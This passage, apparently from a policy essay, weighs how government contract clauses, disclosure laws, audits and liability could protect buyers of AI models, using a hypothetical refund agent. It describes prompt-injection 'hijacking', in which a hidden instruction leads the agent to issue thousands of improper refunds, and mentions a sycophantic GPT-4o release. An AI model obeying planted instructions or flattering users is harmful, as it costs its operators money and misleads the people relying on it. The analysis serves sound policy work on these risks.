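| It learns that it has materially violated the clause | Within 72 hours |
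| An incident affects the model and may affect government data | Within 72 hours of discovery, then daily until resolved |

These deadlines would have helped with some of the failures of 2025, but not all. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o about five days after it began the rollout, so a notice sent on the seventh day would have come too late to prevent harm, but it could still have helped a customer find affected answers. Anthropic took several weeks to understand the faults in its servers, so a contractor could not have passed on that information any sooner.

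The government can also run automated tests of the model for bias, truthfulness, safety and other factors it chooses, so it could measure hijacking itself if the vendor supplied no figure. It can suspend use at any time. MeriTalk also reports that a multi-step agent must summarize the steps it records, and that contractors must disclose whether anyone modified the model to meet a foreign government's requirements.

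Contractors remain responsible even when another company controls the model. Suppose the refund company sold its agent to a federal agency that refunds campsite bookings. The company would have to give the agency these notices, but it would depend on the model developer for much of the information. Legal 500 advises contractors to include matching duties in their supplier agreements. A small contractor's supplier might refuse, and the contractor would then have to accept the risk or give up the sale.

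Even the federal government had to compromise on the clause. The first draft, in March 2026, banned AI components developed or controlled outside the United States, according to Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026). GSA dropped the ban in June after industry objected. PSC (2026), an association of government contractors, argued that the June draft imposed unworkable duties on developers of open-weight models, because contractors would have had to pass the terms on to those developers. The final clause requires contractors to pass duties on only to subcontractors that handle government data.

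Critics also worry about how officials will use their right to test models. *‘Hallelujah’* (Will, 2026) collects some of their reactions. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, supported testing for bias but objected that "unsolicited ideological content", which the government can test for, could mean very different things to different people. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology thought an official could still try to coerce a vendor, though less easily than under the earlier drafts. A published test with a fixed method would be harder to misuse this way, because others could repeat it.

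### Why a small customer cannot demand the same terms

The GSA clause overrides a vendor's conflicting terms of service, including those a user accepts by clicking a button, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. A small company usually has to accept the vendor's terms as they are.

The refund company's account is too small to give it much bargaining power. Suppose its agent makes 100,000 model calls a day, each of which reads 2,000 tokens and writes 200. At DeepSeek's list prices for V4 Pro, a call costs about 0.42 cents, so the yearly bill is

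100,000 × $0.0042 × 365 ≈ $153,000

A large model developer would gain little by negotiating special terms for a customer of that size. If it agreed to report every change in hijacking rates, it would have to track that promise separately for one small account. The federal government can offer far more business, and a vendor that refuses its terms loses access to many agencies at once.

Under standard terms, suppliers of hosted software commonly provide it "as is", without a warranty that it will work correctly or suit the customer's purpose. They also commonly limit their liability to roughly what the customer paid over the previous year. Suppose the model developer's terms follow this pattern, and an attacker uses one hidden instruction to obtain 5,000 refunds of $50 each, a loss of $250,000. Even if the refund company proved that the developer had broken the contract, it could recover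 at most about $153,000 under that limit. Without a warranty about hidden instructions, the company might not be able to prove a breach.

The company can also protect itself by capping refunds, keeping a second model ready and limiting its own liability to the shops. But it would not learn from these measures how often the model obeys an attacker.

### From self-reporting to outside checks

Both approaches depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. Hickok (2026) criticises OMB's memorandum for letting vendors evaluate their own models and for applying little scrutiny to existing contracts. OMB asks agencies to amend those contracts where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend them.

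Bommasani and colleagues recommended a "trust but verify" policy, in which developers publish information and outsiders check it. They proposed legal protection for independent evaluators, so that a developer could not easily use its terms of service or the courts against people who test its models. They also recommended protecting whistleblowers.

SB 53 adopted only part of this. It protects employees responsible for assessing critical safety risks if they report violations or serious dangers, which gives the Attorney General a possible source of evidence against a false report. A large developer must also describe how it uses outside evaluators, but the Act does not require it to hire any, so a developer could comply by reporting that it used none.

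In June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues reported that legislators in Illinois and New York were considering bills under which developers would publish safety protocols for the most severe risks and undergo annual third-party audits. An auditor with access to internal records could check whether a developer ran the tests it described and whether its summary left out bad results, which outsiders can rarely tell from a published report.

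Such an audit would help the refund company only indirectly. An auditor who confirmed that a developer had followed its protocol for biological weapons would have no reason to measure hijacking by email. Annual audits are also slow compared with model releases. OpenAI, for example, planned to replace Astra after about a month. And an auditor the developer chooses and pays may hesitate to criticise it, so an audit law also needs rules on auditors' qualifications and independence.

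### Whether contracts and liability would work better

There is a good argument for relying on contracts and liability instead of published reports. A contract can cover the customer's actual product, whereas a public report has to serve everyone. The refund company could ask for a hijacking rate measured with its own filters in place and require notice of each new version. A supplier that gave a false answer would risk losing payment or having to compensate the customer. If developers had to pay for the harm their models caused, they would also have a reason to fix faults that legislators had not thought to include in disclosure requirements.

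Contract terms work for buyers who can negotiate, as GSA's clause shows. A law could help smaller buyers by making certain warranties compulsory or by voiding very low caps on liability. Without such a law, the customers least able to test a model would also have the weakest contracts.

Another weakness of liability is that the customer has to prove what caused the loss. If a hidden instruction triggers an improper refund, the developer can blame the refund company's prompt, the hosting service's filter or the shop for allowing large payments without approval. Some of these arguments would be fair, since the company controls the payment limit. But the company would need the developer's test results and logs to answer them, so a liability rule works better when the developer also has a duty to disclose.

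The threat of lawsuits may also make developers more secretive about risk results, as Wan and colleagues suggested. Requiring every developer to report the same tests would reduce this problem, because a company could no longer protect itself by staying silent.

Published results also let the refund company compare hijacking rates when it needs to, before it chooses a supplier, whereas compensation comes after the money is gone, if at all. A published rate could also strengthen the contract. The company could ask the supplier to promise that later versions will do no worse on the same test, which is a much smaller request than asking it to run a new one.
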